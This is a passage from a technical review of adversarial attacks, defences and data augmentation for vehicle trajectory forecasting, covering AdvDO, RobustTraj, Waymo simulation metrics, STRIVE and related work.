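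The equivalent of Cutout would be to delete an agent. If the deleted agent was the car in front, the driver behind now brakes for no reason. Recordings already contain some unexplained braking, as Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*. The recording vehicle's sensors may detect a car slowing down but not the obstacle that caused it, and a model trained on such data can learn to brake without a cause. Deleting agents would add more such examples. Hiding a single past position is safer, because real trackers also miss cars, but it adds no new movement.

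Rotating a whole scene, including its map and future trajectories, is always safe because it leaves every distance, speed and gap unchanged. But many models first convert positions to a frame centred on one agent and aligned with its heading. This undoes the rotation exactly, so the model receives the same numbers as before. All the entries that Montali and colleagues reviewed in the 2023 Waymo challenge used such agent-centred frames. Mirroring the scene still changes the model's input, but it turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which is of little use for a car that will only drive on the right.

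### What half a metre does to acceleration

Another simple idea is to add small errors to the recorded positions, like noise on pixels. Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 m/s and the errors move its positions alternately 0.5 metres forward and 0.5 metres back. At two positions a second:

1. The true distance between positions is 5 metres. With the errors it becomes 4 metres, then 6, then 4.
2. The apparent speed is therefore 8 m/s, then 12, then 8.
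3. The speed changes by 4 m/s every half-second, an acceleration of 8 m/s² that reverses direction at every step.

Position errors that alternate between +ε and −ε at intervals of Δt imply an acceleration of 4ε/Δt². At two positions a second, a 1-metre budget allows 16 m/s², and at ten positions a second even 0.5 metres would give 200 m/s². Zhang and colleagues' limits for nuScenes are 2.55 m/s² along the road and 0.94 m/s² across it, which at two positions a second would allow alternating errors of only 16 centimetres along the road and 6 centimetres across it. Independent random errors produce accelerations that are a little smaller, but a standard deviation of 10 centimetres still adds about 1 m/s².

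Moving all four past positions 0.5 metres to the left, on the other hand, adds no acceleration. Both changes have the same l∞ size, but a driver could produce only the uniform shift. A distance budget alone is therefore a poor test of whether a changed trajectory is realistic.

Limits taken from the data don't fully solve the problem, because the recorded positions are sparse and noisy. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) notes that the highest acceleration estimated from nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². Zhang and colleagues' limit for Apolloscape is 9.9 m/s² along the road. The zigzag above would stay within that limit and exceed only their limit on how fast acceleration changes.

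### Keeping the attack drivable

AdvDO, developed largely by the team behind RobustTraj, changes what the attacker controls. Instead of moving positions directly, it changes how the car accelerates and steers, and calculates the positions from that. The calculation uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as a point that moves in the direction it faces:

- speed: vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ Δt
- heading: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ κₜ Δt
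- position: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ cos θₜ Δt and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ sin θₜ Δt

Here a is the acceleration and κ the curvature of the path, which depends on the steering angle. All these equations are differentiable, so PGD can work out how a little more throttle or steering at any moment would change the forecast error. The attack runs as follows:

1. Fill in the gaps between the recorded positions with straight lines, to get a path with many more points.
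2. Adjust acceleration and curvature until the path passes through the recorded positions and stays within the limits of a real vehicle.
3. Use PGD to change acceleration and curvature so that the forecast error rises. Penalties discourage the path from straying more than about 1 metre from the original, coming close to other agents or exceeding the vehicle's limits.

Cao and colleagues compared AdvDO with Zhang and colleagues' search on 150 nuScenes scenes. They also ran a corrected search with real vehicle limits. Both forecasting models below, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, had access to a map.

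| Attack | ADE, AgentFormer | ADE, Trajectron++ | Paths beyond the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 1.88 m | 0% |
| Search by Zhang and colleagues | 2.34 m | 2.53 m | 10–12% |
| Search with real vehicle limits | 1.88 m | 1.93 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, current state fixed | 2.23 m | 2.48 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, current state free | 3.39 m | 3.20 m | 0% |

With real vehicle limits, the search barely raised the error because it shrinks the entire perturbation whenever one part breaks a limit. AdvDO instead looks for the most harmful path among the drivable ones, and its results show that these models are vulnerable to realistic driving too. The attack used to test RobustTraj has a distance budget but no vehicle model. With a budget of 1 metre, it raised AgentFormer's ADE to 8.57 metres. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but some of that extra error probably comes from paths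 that no car could follow.

The attack mainly affects the forecast for the attacker's own car. AgentFormer's average error for the other agents was 2.03 metres under attack, slightly higher than the 1.83 without it. The wrong forecasts could still cause accidents. When a simulated self-driving car followed a six-second plan without updating it, the attack led to collisions in 26 of the 150 scenes with one planner and 10 with another. Replanning every half-second reduced these to 12 and 7. The other cars in these simulations replayed their recorded paths and couldn't swerve or brake to avoid a crash, so collisions might be rarer in real traffic.

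Five licensed drivers judged 50 of AdvDO's paths and on average found only 2.2 that broke traffic rules, but a legal and drivable path can still change what a reasonable forecast would be. Much of AdvDO's effect depends on letting the car's current position and speed change. When these were fixed, AgentFormer's error rose by 22% instead of 85%. A car that is now closer to the next lane and moving faster is more likely to take a different path, but the attack still scores the forecast against the original future. Cao and colleagues warn that large changes to the past make it unclear whether the model was wrong or the situation had changed. Perturbed photographs that no longer show their original class cause the same problem.

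Drivable attacks were also better for adversarial training. Against AdvDO, AgentFormer's ADE was 2.54 metres after training on AdvDO's paths and 2.81 after training on those from the original search. Against the search, the errors were 2.42 and 2.72 metres. But the ordinary model's error against the search was only 2.34 metres, so neither kind of adversarial training helped there. Both also made forecasts worse on unaltered traffic. Adversarial training alone is evidently not enough here either, which raises the question of what extra data would help.

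### The conditions for useful data

The first of Gowal and colleagues' four conditions for generated images is an accurate labeller. This is easy to check for photographs because each one has a single right class. For trajectories, the label is a joint future for all the agents, which is much harder to supply for three reasons.

- It has to change with the past. If a training example moves a car forward by several metres, its future must start from the new place, and the driver behind may have to slow down.
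- A forecasting model used as a pseudo-labeller has to pick one of many valid futures. If 60% of drivers go straight on and 40% turn, a labeller that always picks the likeliest future never produces a turn.
- The agents' futures have to fit together. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, and either is equally likely to go first. A labeller that gives each car an independent 50% chance of going sends both into the gap a quarter of the time and makes both wait another quarter of the time.

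Sampling a joint future from a very good model would avoid these errors. But each scene has only one recorded future, so nobody can check directly whether the model gives the alternatives the right probabilities.

The theory for images also assumes that two realistic inputs within the perturbation budget of each other have the same label. This assumption fails for traffic even without an attack, because two identical pasts can lead to different futures. A robust forecaster therefore has to keep its whole predicted range of likely futures stable, not just a single answer for each past.

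Realism is also harder to achieve, since a scene can fail in physical, map-related or social ways. A smooth, drivable path may lead through a building, a path that follows the road may pass through another car, and a path that avoids every collision may leave gaps that no human driver would accept. AdvDO's bicycle model covers only physical realism, so the attack needs a separate penalty for getting too close to other agents.

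Coverage is hard to achieve because dangerous situations are rare in recordings. Montali and colleagues note that the Waymo data contain few examples of unusual driving. They also warn that removing every collision from simulated traffic makes it less realistic, because some real drivers are distracted. Additional examples would complement the recordings most in these rare cases, but invented ones may be unrealistic. Cao and colleagues show a scene from STRIVE, an earlier learned generator, in which a car drives in the wrong lane to hit the self-driving car.

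This creates a trade-off that hardly exists for images. If an added trajectory stays close to the recording, the recorded futures of the other agents remain roughly correct, but the example adds little. A trajectory further from the recording could add more, but the recorded futures become less reliable. A heavily altered scene needs a traffic simulator to generate new behaviour for every agent in it.

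### A substitute for FID

FID can't be applied directly to simulated traffic because it evaluates a collection as a whole, while traffic has to be realistic for its particular scene. A left turn may be common in the dataset but impossible at a particular junction. Montali and colleagues likewise object that FID is insensitive to individual examples.

Simpler measures of realism have flaws. A simulation in which every car stays parked has no collisions, so a low collision rate doesn't show realism. Average displacement error (ADE) penalises a simulated driver for turning left when the real one turned right, even though both turns were reasonable.

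The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge asks a different question: how likely is the real recording under the simulator's own distribution? A simulator receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 agents. It has to work in closed loop, which means that agents observe the updated scene ten times a second and can react to one another. The original score uses nine measurements:

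- Movement: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- Interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions, and time to collision with the vehicle ahead
- Map: distance to the road edge, and leaving the road

For each measurement, the scoring program builds a histogram from the simulated values and finds the share that fall in the same bin as the real value. Suppose 25% of a car's simulated speeds share a bin with its real speed at one time step, and 4% do at another. The likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.04, and their geometric mean is 0.1. The program takes this mean over all time steps for each of the nine measurements, then computes a weighted average of the results in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

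This score measures diversity as well as realism, because a simulator that repeats one future assigns no probability to any other. In Montali and colleagues' tests, one forecasting model scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.421 when it drew different ones. Its average displacement error, without taking the minimum over futures, was about 6.8 metres both times, so it did not reflect the difference. The best entry of 2023 scored 0.645, and a simple simulator that keeps every agent at constant speed and direction scored 0.287.

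Even a perfect copy of the real future, repeated 32 times, scored only 0.722, because the histograms combine values from all time steps. A car that speeds up over eight seconds fills several bins, so no single bin gets a probability of 1. Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as a practical ceiling, but only for that version of the score. The 2023 winner scored 0.5168 under the original rules, according to *Multiverse Transformer* (2023). Its score rose to 0.645 when Waymo improved the collision and off-road calculations. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) reported 0.7858 on that year's challenge. Scores from different years therefore can't be compared directly.

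A high score doesn't guarantee safe or sensible traffic either. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested a strong simulator that scored 0.7647 but had a collision rate of 4.7% and an off-road rate of 12.5%. When they used explicit rules to steer it away from bad behaviour, the collision rate fell to 4.2%, but the score also dropped, to 0.7611. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a similar conflict. A simulator trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more and completed fewer journeys than agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves.

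Part of the reason is that the score covers only selected agents, so a crash elsewhere in the scene may not count. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) recommends also measuring the consistency of the whole scene, for example by the rate of collisions between any two simulated agents. Developers also now optimise for the score itself. Pei and colleagues use it as the training reward, which makes it less useful as an independent check on their simulator.

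The score has two deeper limits for augmentation. First, it measures agreement with recordings, so a simulator that replayed them would score best, and like FID, it doesn't measure whether the added traffic complements the training set. Second, it can only be computed against a recorded future. Researchers can use it to test a simulator on unaltered scenes, but once they change a car's past, no recording exists of what the other drivers would have done.

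## Augmenting trajectories with a model of vehicle motion

RobustTraj alters recorded scenes rather than simulating new traffic from scratch. It pushes each agent's path a short way in a random direction and uses the bicycle model to keep the new path drivable. Cao and colleagues then run adversarial training on the recorded and altered scenes together. They hoped the added scenes would reduce robust overfitting and limit the harm that adversarial training does to forecasts of ordinary traffic. Their results give much stronger evidence that the scenes limit this harm than that they reduce overfitting.

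### Pushing every agent

The method treats each path as a sequence of states, each with a position, a curvature κ and an acceleration a. It makes a new scene in four steps:

1. Pick a direction at random for each agent: forward, backward, left or right.
2. Adjust the agent's controls so that its path moves in that direction.
3. While doing so, penalise paths that come close to other agents.
4. Limit how far any position can move, so that the agent stays in its lane.

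The controls are the acceleration and the rate at which curvature changes, written κ̇. In AdvDO the attack sets the curvature directly, but here it builds up gradually, as it does when a driver turns the wheel:

κₜ₊₁ = κₜ + κ̇ₜ Δt

The rest of the bicycle model works as before. The optimisation minimises

L_dyn = L_d + γ L_col

L_d = (X − X_aug) · d

L_col = 1/(n − 1) · Σ over other agents i of 1 / (‖X_aug − Xᵢ‖ + 1)

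X is the recorded path, X_aug is the altered one, d is a unit vector in the chosen direction, and n is the number of agents. Moving a position 1 metre along d lowers L_d by 1. The collision penalty for a single neighbour is 1 at zero distance, 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.1 at 9 metres. With two neighbours, at 1 and 9 metres, L_col is the average of their penalties, 0.3.

The random directions make the added examples diverse. Ten agents with four possible directions each give about a million combinations for one scene, although every combination stays close to the recording. The other parts of the method keep the examples realistic. The bicycle model rules out impossible movements, the penalty discourages collisions, and the limit on movement keeps agents in their lanes.

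The penalty may be too weak to prevent collisions. If two cars are side by side in neighbouring lanes, with their centres 3.7 metres apart, and each moves 1 metre towards the other, their centres end up 1.7 metres apart. That is about the width of a car, so they touch. As written, though, the formula uses the distance from each altered path to the other car's recorded path, which is still 2.7 metres. The penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.27, while L_d falls by 1. If these are the only cars in the scene, γ has to be about 14 or more to keep each shift below 1 metre. Cao and colleagues don't give the value of γ.

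### Where do the new futures come from?

Training needs a future Y for every past X. Cao and colleagues draw pairs of X and Y from both the recordings and the added data, but they don't explain how they obtain the new futures. Part of their notation suggests that the bicycle model generates the future along with the past, but their description of the same augmentation in AdvDO doesn't confirm or rule this out.

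The choice could matter a lot. Suppose a car has been driving at 10 m/s and the augmentation makes it finish 1 metre ahead of its recorded position. Four past positions cover 1.5 seconds, so the car has to accelerate at about 0.9 m/s² and is then going 1.3 m/s faster than in the recording. If it keeps that speed for the six seconds of the forecast, it ends up 9 metres beyond the recorded endpoint.

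There are at least three ways to supply the future:

- Keep the recorded future. The car then appears to brake at about 6 m/s² for no reason, and the model learns to discount small changes in the past. Adversarial training already teaches it this.
- Move the whole recorded future forward by 1 metre. The positions now join up, but the car still loses its extra speed at once.
- Generate the future with the bicycle model. The path is smooth, but no driver chose it, and the other drivers don't respond to it.

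Cao and colleagues found that adding these examples improved forecasts of ordinary traffic, so the futures in the examples probably weren't badly wrong. But anyone reproducing the method from this description has to guess at an important step.

### An attack that doesn't depend on chance

Forecasting models that sample several possible futures are harder to attack than image classifiers. AgentFormer, the main model in these experiments, is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). It samples a list of numbers Z, called a latent code, from a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the past. A decoder then turns the past and Z into a future for every agent. One code might produce a left turn and another a right turn.

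The obvious attack searches for a perturbation that makes even the best of K random forecasts inaccurate. Each step of the search draws new codes, so the gradient may point towards moving the car left at one step and right at the next. This weakens the attack, and adversarial training with it doesn't teach the model much.

RobustTraj's deterministic attack always uses the mean μ of the Gaussian instead of a random draw:

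maximise over δ in S: ‖forecast(X + δ, Ẑ) − Y‖², with Ẑ = μ(X + δ)

The gradient now follows one fixed path through the whole model. Cao and colleagues also tried two attacks on only part of the model. The latent attack is designed to change the distribution of codes as much as possible, and the context attack is designed to change the model's internal encoding of the past. Neither directly targets the forecast error, and both were weaker against an undefended model.

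### Why a model may learn to ignore the past

A stronger attack can also make the model's encoding of the past too noisy to be useful. Adversarial training keeps changing the perturbed pasts, and a small change in position can become a very large change in the encoding. The model may then stop relying on the encoding and generate typical futures instead.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST digits. They gave a CVAE the top-left quarter of each digit and trained it to generate the other three quarters. The generated digit depended on the given quarter when they trained the CVAE on clean quarters, but when they trained it on adversarially perturbed ones, each latent code produced the same digit whatever the quarter showed.

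To measure the effect, they used a digit classifier with 99% accuracy. For each of 10,000 test images, they generated ten completions and recorded the classifier's confidence that these showed the original digit. Confidence fell as the training noise increased. Random black and white pixels had the same effect as adversarial noise, but only when the noise was much heavier. The experiment makes the explanation plausible for traffic, though it doesn't show how much a forecasting model ignores the past.

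RobustTraj adds two terms to the loss to prevent this:

L_total(X + δ, Y) + L_total(X, Y) + β ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖

L_total is the forecasting model's usual loss, and f(X) is the model's encoding of the past. The first term trains the model on the attacked past, and the second, the clean-data term, trains it on the unattacked past, which stays the same throughout training. The third term, the regulariser, penalises differences between the two encodings.

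The weight β is 0.1. In tests without the clean-data term or augmentation, higher values made forecasts of ordinary traffic worse without improving robustness. Each training step uses two PGD steps, and Cao and colleagues found that more made little difference.

### Random perturbations and smoothing

The earlier defences came from Zhang and colleagues, who noticed that adversarial paths change acceleration unusually often. They tried three remedies:

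- Data augmentation adds random perturbations to some of the training paths, within the same physical limits as their attack.
- Smoothing averages each position with its neighbours, either in both training and testing or in testing alone.
- Detection flags paths whose acceleration varies too much, so that only those need smoothing.

Cao and colleagues describe the first of these as augmentation "with adversarial examples", but Zhang and colleagues used random perturbations. They rejected adversarial training because it required a lot of computation and, in their view, didn't generalise well to attackers with different goals. It isn't clear which version Cao and colleagues tested.

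On Apolloscape, augmentation combined with smoothing in training reduced the error under attack by 26% on average but raised the error on normal traffic by 11%. Smoothing every path only at test time reduced the error under attack by 13% and raised the error on normal traffic by 28%. Adding the detector cut that increase to 6%, with almost the same benefit under attack. The detector caught 88% of adversarial paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew about the defence, so these figures don't depend on keeping it secret.

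An attacker can get around smoothing by driving smoothly. If a path zigzags 0.5 metres to either side, averaging each position with its two neighbours reduces the zigzag to 0.17 metres. But if the attacker moves the whole path 0.5 metres to the left, averaging does not reduce the shift.

### Results on nuScenes

The table gives Cao and colleagues' comparison of the defences on AgentFormer. For defences that depend on the perturbation budget, they trained a separate model for each budget, and they tested with 20 PGD steps. All errors are in metres.

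| Defence | Clean ADE, 0.5 m | Robust ADE, 0.5 m | Clean ADE, 1 m | Robust ADE, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 5.09 | 1.86 | 8.57 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 2.56 | 6.81 |
| Data augmentation | 2.10 | 4.35 | 2.08 | 7.22 |
| Smoothing in training and testing | 2.11 | 4.19 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Smoothing in testing only | 2.40 | 4.43 | 2.41 | 7.44 |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 2.17 | 4.14 | 2.13 | 6.62 |
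| Detection and smoothing in testing | 2.08 | 4.45 | 2.03 | 7.59 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 2.86 |

At 0.5 metres, RobustTraj reduced the error under attack by 46% and raised the clean error by about 3%. At 1 metre the reduction was 67%, for a 5% rise in clean error. Compared with the best of the earlier defences at that budget, its error under attack was 57% lower. (Cao and colleagues put this improvement at 45% in their text and 21% in their abstract, but neither figure matches their table.)

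RobustTraj also made Social-GAN more robust. Social-GAN is an older and less accurate model, trained to generate future trajectories that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. At 1 metre, the error under attack fell from 20.15 to 6.94 metres, while the clean error rose from 4.80 to 5.07.

The defended AgentFormer still makes serious mistakes. Under the 1-metre attack, its miss rate, the share of forecasts too far from the real path, was 51%. That was lower than the undefended model's 88%, but well above its own 31% on unaltered traffic.

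The main attack has no physical limits, so Cao and colleagues also used the physically limited attack from Zhang and colleagues. At 1 metre, this attack raised the undefended AgentFormer's ADE only to 3.34 metres. RobustTraj reduced it to 2.21, while plain adversarial training (3.52) and augmentation with smoothing (3.44) were both worse than no defence. RobustTraj's advantage therefore doesn't depend on physically impossible driving, though it is much smaller in metres under the physically limited attack.

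Doubling the budget from 0.5 to 1 metre barely increased RobustTraj's error, from 2.73 to 2.86. This could mean that the model has learned to ignore small movements, or that PGD often misses the worst ones. Cao and colleagues don't report a test with a gradient-free attack like the one in AutoAttack, which could reveal whether PGD missed them.

### What the augmentation contributes

These results are for the whole method. To see what each part contributes, Cao and colleagues used mini-AgentFormer, a smaller version of AgentFormer with no map and one transformer layer instead of two. They began with the deterministic attack and added the other parts one at a time.

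| Training | Clean ADE, 0.5 m | Robust ADE, 0.5 m | Clean ADE, 1 m | Robust ADE, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.05 | 6.86 | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.75 | 5.44 | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Latent attack | 2.55 | 4.10 | 2.70 | 4.71 |
| Context attack | 2.47 | 3.94 | 2.59 | 4.78 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 | 3.88 | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| … with regulariser | 2.29 | 3.76 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
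| … and clean-data term | 2.23 | 3.71 | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| … and augmentation | 2.14 | 3.69 | 2.11 | 3.82 |

Augmentation hardly affected robustness. It lowered the error under attack by 2 centimetres at the smaller budget and 1 centimetre at the larger one. With a budget of 1 metre, the full method reduced that error by 7.71 metres compared with no defence, and nearly all of this came from adversarial training with a better attack. Even the clean-data term, which is the ordinary training loss, contributed 45 centimetres.

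On unaltered traffic, augmentation reduced the error by 9 centimetres at the smaller budget and 8 at the larger. That is only about 4%, but it removed roughly half of the remaining gap between the defended and undefended models. The regulariser reduced the error more, by 32 and 24 centimetres.

Cao and colleagues had already found a similar benefit without adversarial training. In AdvDO, adding trajectories made in the same way lowered the full AgentFormer's clean ADE from 1.83 to 1.69 metres, a 7.7% reduction (they report 9%). The augmentation therefore seems to help as ordinary data augmentation does, by making the model more accurate on new scenes.

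On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a million generated images raised robust accuracy by more than six points. One likely reason for the difference is that the added trajectories stay close to the recordings. Staying in the lane limits a sideways shift to about 1 metre, which is also the attacker's larger budget, so an attack on a recorded scene can already reach many of the paths that the augmentation would add. Image augmentation goes much further, since shifting a photograph by four pixels can change its pixel values by far more than 8/255. The added trajectories may therefore lack complementarity even if they are realistic and varied.

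Cao and colleagues report one figure per setting in the ablation, with no spread between repeated runs, so the gains of 1 and 2 centimetres could be chance. They always added augmentation last, after the other parts had removed most of the error. They didn't compare augmentation with a simpler method, such as random perturbations of the same size, so the results don't show whether the bicycle model or the random directions were needed. They also report no learning curves, which would have shown whether the added scenes reduced robust overfitting.

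### Realism and diversity without a direct test

Cao and colleagues didn't measure the realism or diversity of the added scenes. Their checks in AdvDO covered only attack paths, in which a single car changes its movement. The augmentation moves every agent at once, so it can create conflicts between cars that these checks wouldn't reveal.

They argue that the improvement in clean ADE further supports the trajectories' fidelity, but better results don't prove realism, since even very blurry images made CIFAR-10 classifiers slightly more robust. One could test realism directly by counting how often altered agents collide or leave the road, and by comparing their speeds and gaps with recorded ones. For diversity, a nearest-neighbour test like the one for images could show whether the new scenes resemble anything besides the recordings they came from.

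### Ten collisions avoided

To test whether a lower forecasting error leads to safer driving, Cao and colleagues connected AgentFormer to a planner that chooses a path from the forecasts and keeps updating it. The attacker altered a car's path by up to 1 metre over a series of forecasts. Under attack, the undefended model led to ten collisions, all of which the RobustTraj model avoided. In one example, combining data augmentation with smoothing did not prevent the crash.

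Cao and colleagues describe this as a 100% reduction in serious accidents, but their test can't support that claim. They report only the ten cases in which the undefended model crashed, so the defended model could do no worse. They don't report how many scenes they tried, or whether the defended model crashed in scenes that the undefended model had handled safely. Even if the ten cases were a random sample of the undefended model's crashes, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

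It is also unclear whether Cao and colleagues designed a new attack against the defended model. If they reused paths designed to fool the undefended one, the test was easier than the forecasting tests. As in the AdvDO simulations, the other cars only replayed their recorded movements. A car can also avoid collisions by braking too often, and Cao and colleagues don't report how much the defended car braked. The test covers RobustTraj as a whole, so it can't show that augmentation alone made driving safer.

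### Other defences and more varied recordings

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, 2022), which appeared a few months before RobustTraj, claimed to present the first adversarial training method for trajectory forecasting. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) reviews 17 papers and concludes that performance on unaltered traffic tends to get worse when training includes perturbations. The augmentation's small gain in clean ADE is therefore more useful than it might seem, because it reduces a loss of accuracy that many defences share.

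Newer work has tried to avoid that drawback with randomised smoothing, which runs a model on several noisy copies of its input and combines the forecasts. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing consistently improved the robustness of several models without making them less accurate on normal traffic. It also takes little computation, since it doesn't require an attack at every training step. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *TrajRS* to certify pedestrian forecasts, which means proving how far an attacker can move the input before a stated guarantee no longer holds. They argue that defences without such proofs often fail against more sophisticated attacks. That is a reason to be careful with RobustTraj's figures, which cover only the attacks its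 developers tried.

Some evidence suggests that more varied recordings improve robustness. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, tests four models under attack. Three lost less accuracy when trained on Argoverse 2, a large and varied dataset, than on rounD, a smaller one that focuses on roundabouts. The fourth, ADAPT, did not, so architecture matters too. The datasets differ in both size and variety, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Argoverse 2 adds whole new situations, whereas RobustTraj only moves agents within their lanes.

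## Learned generators for traffic scenes and text

In the image experiments, researchers drew many new examples from a generator, trained adversarially on them, and tested the finished model by running an attack against it. No known study of traffic forecasting does all three. Several do one or two, using learned generators that change a scene far more than RobustTraj's small shifts do. The closest match outside images is a 2026 study of language models.

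### Generating a joint future

A generated scene is only useful if the agents' futures fit together. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, approach this with a conditional variational autoencoder, the same kind of model as AgentFormer. Their method, STRIVE, takes two seconds of recorded traffic from nuScenes and generates the next six:

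1. A network reads every vehicle's past, its size and type, and the map around it.
2. For each vehicle, the network outputs a Gaussian distribution over latent codes, and the method draws one code from it.
3. At each time step, a decoder passes information between the vehicles and then outputs an acceleration and a change in turning speed for each one.
4. A bicycle model turns these into new positions, and the decoder moves on to the next time step.

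The vehicles' futures depend on each other even though their codes are independent, because the decoder takes the other vehicles into account at every step. If two cars reach a narrow gap and both have codes for going first, the decoder can still make one of them slow down.

Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, use a diffusion model instead. It takes 100 denoising steps to produce a vehicle's accelerations and turning rates, which a simple motion model converts into a path. The diffusion model generates each vehicle's path separately, but the vehicles react to one another because each replans twice a second from the latest positions.

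Rempe and colleagues tested whether a learned model adds anything to a hand-built bicycle model of vehicle motion by making a second version of their attack that controlled a single car through the bicycle model alone. In scenes where both versions caused a crash, the attacking car's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with the learned model and 2.00 m/s² without it. The car left the drivable area in 10.8% of scenes with the learned model and 16.5% without it. The learned model therefore made the driving more realistic, though still far from perfect.

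Both methods start from a recorded scene. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes TrafficGen, which instead builds completely new scenes by adding agents one at a time and then predicting their movements.

### Steering towards rare scenes

A generator trained on recorded traffic mostly produces ordinary driving. To produce near-crashes, STRIVE searches for latent codes that bring another vehicle close to the self-driving car, with a penalty that keeps the codes likely under the learned distribution. The search adjusts all the other vehicles together, and whichever is closest to a collision becomes the attacker.

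The recordings contain no collisions, so a strong realism penalty would also prevent collisions in the generated scenes. STRIVE therefore relaxes the penalty for the likely attacker. A car that accounts for 90% of the collision objective has its realism penalty reduced to a tenth of the normal weight. The method therefore constrains the attacker's behaviour least, though the bicycle model still keeps its path physically possible.

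Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, choose among forecasts instead of searching for codes. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training. It trains a driving agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. A standard forecasting model proposes 32 futures for one opposing car, each with a probability, and CAT compares them with the agent's last five drives through the same scene:

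score of a future = its probability × Σ over recent drives of (probability of the drive × chance of a collision)

Suppose the five drives are equally likely. A future with a probability of 40% that hits none of them scores 0. One with a probability of 10% that hits two of the five scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and one with a probability of 2% that hits all five scores 0.02. CAT picks the second, which is the best compromise between plausible and dangerous. (The real score also favours earlier collisions slightly.)

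If the second future had missed as well, CAT would have picked the third, however improbable. This may be partly why *RCG* (2025) criticises CAT for often producing unrealistic attackers. RCG bases its own scenes on the structure of real crashes.

Diffusion models allow a third approach, guidance. At each denoising step, the model predicts an average μ for the next, slightly cleaner version of the controls, while a preset noise schedule fixes the spread Σ around it. Guidance shifts the average:

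next version ~ Normal(μ + Σg, Σ)

Here g is the gradient of a score that measures how well the path obeys a chosen rule. If the rule is a speed limit and the car is going too fast, g points towards lower accelerations. Zhong and colleagues limit the size of each shift so that the result stays close to what the model would have produced without it. For rules that involve several vehicles, such as avoiding collisions, they denoise all the vehicles' paths at once and shift each path using its own gradient.

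They tested this on 20-second simulations of nuScenes scenes. In each pair below, the first figure is for the plain diffusion model, and the second is for the model with guidance, after choosing the best of several samples. Realism deviation compares accelerations and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, with those in the recordings. Failures are vehicles that crash or leave the road. Lower is better in every column.

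| Rule | Rule violation | Realism deviation | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 30.1% → 16.5% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.396 → 0.855 | 30.1% → 17.9% |
| Avoid collisions | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 30.1% → 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 30.1% → 45.5% |
| Reach a given point | 7.052 → 1.943 | 0.396 → 0.564 | 30.1% → 38.7% |

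Guidance reduced violations of every rule but made the driving less realistic for four of the five rules. The unguided model is also a worrying source of training data, since three in ten of its vehicles crashed or left the road without being directed to. Zhong and colleagues guided the model only towards ordinary driving and didn't train anything on the results. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) uses nearly the same formula and includes risky behaviour among the possible objectives.

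A scene can also be rare because its road is unusual, rather than because a driver is dangerous. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, bend recorded roads into single turns, double turns and ripples, and move the vehicles to match. They use hand-written functions, arguing that a learned generator may produce artefacts and can't go beyond the roads in its training data. For each scene, they search for the bend that causes the most predicted positions to fall off the road.

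LaneGCN, a leading forecasting model at the time, predicted that a car would leave the road in 1% of the original scenes and 66% of the bent ones. Bahari and colleagues then searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads, and found real places where the model failed too. They suspect that in most recordings a car's future path can be predicted from its past path, so the model could do well without learning much from the map. If so, the bent roads complement the original data in a way that RobustTraj's scenes may not.

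### Scenes with no way out

A realistic scene can still be useless for training if the self-driving car crashes whatever it does, as when other cars close in from several sides. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, explain why such scenes harm reinforcement learning. Every action gets about the same large penalty, so the agent can't learn which is better, and it may become overcautious in all traffic. Images that an attack has turned into another class cause a similar problem.

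After STRIVE causes a crash, it runs a second search for a path that would have let the self-driving car avoid it. It found such a path in 86.8% of the crashes it had caused for a rule-based planner, and it discards the rest. Crashes from behind were the least likely to have such a path.

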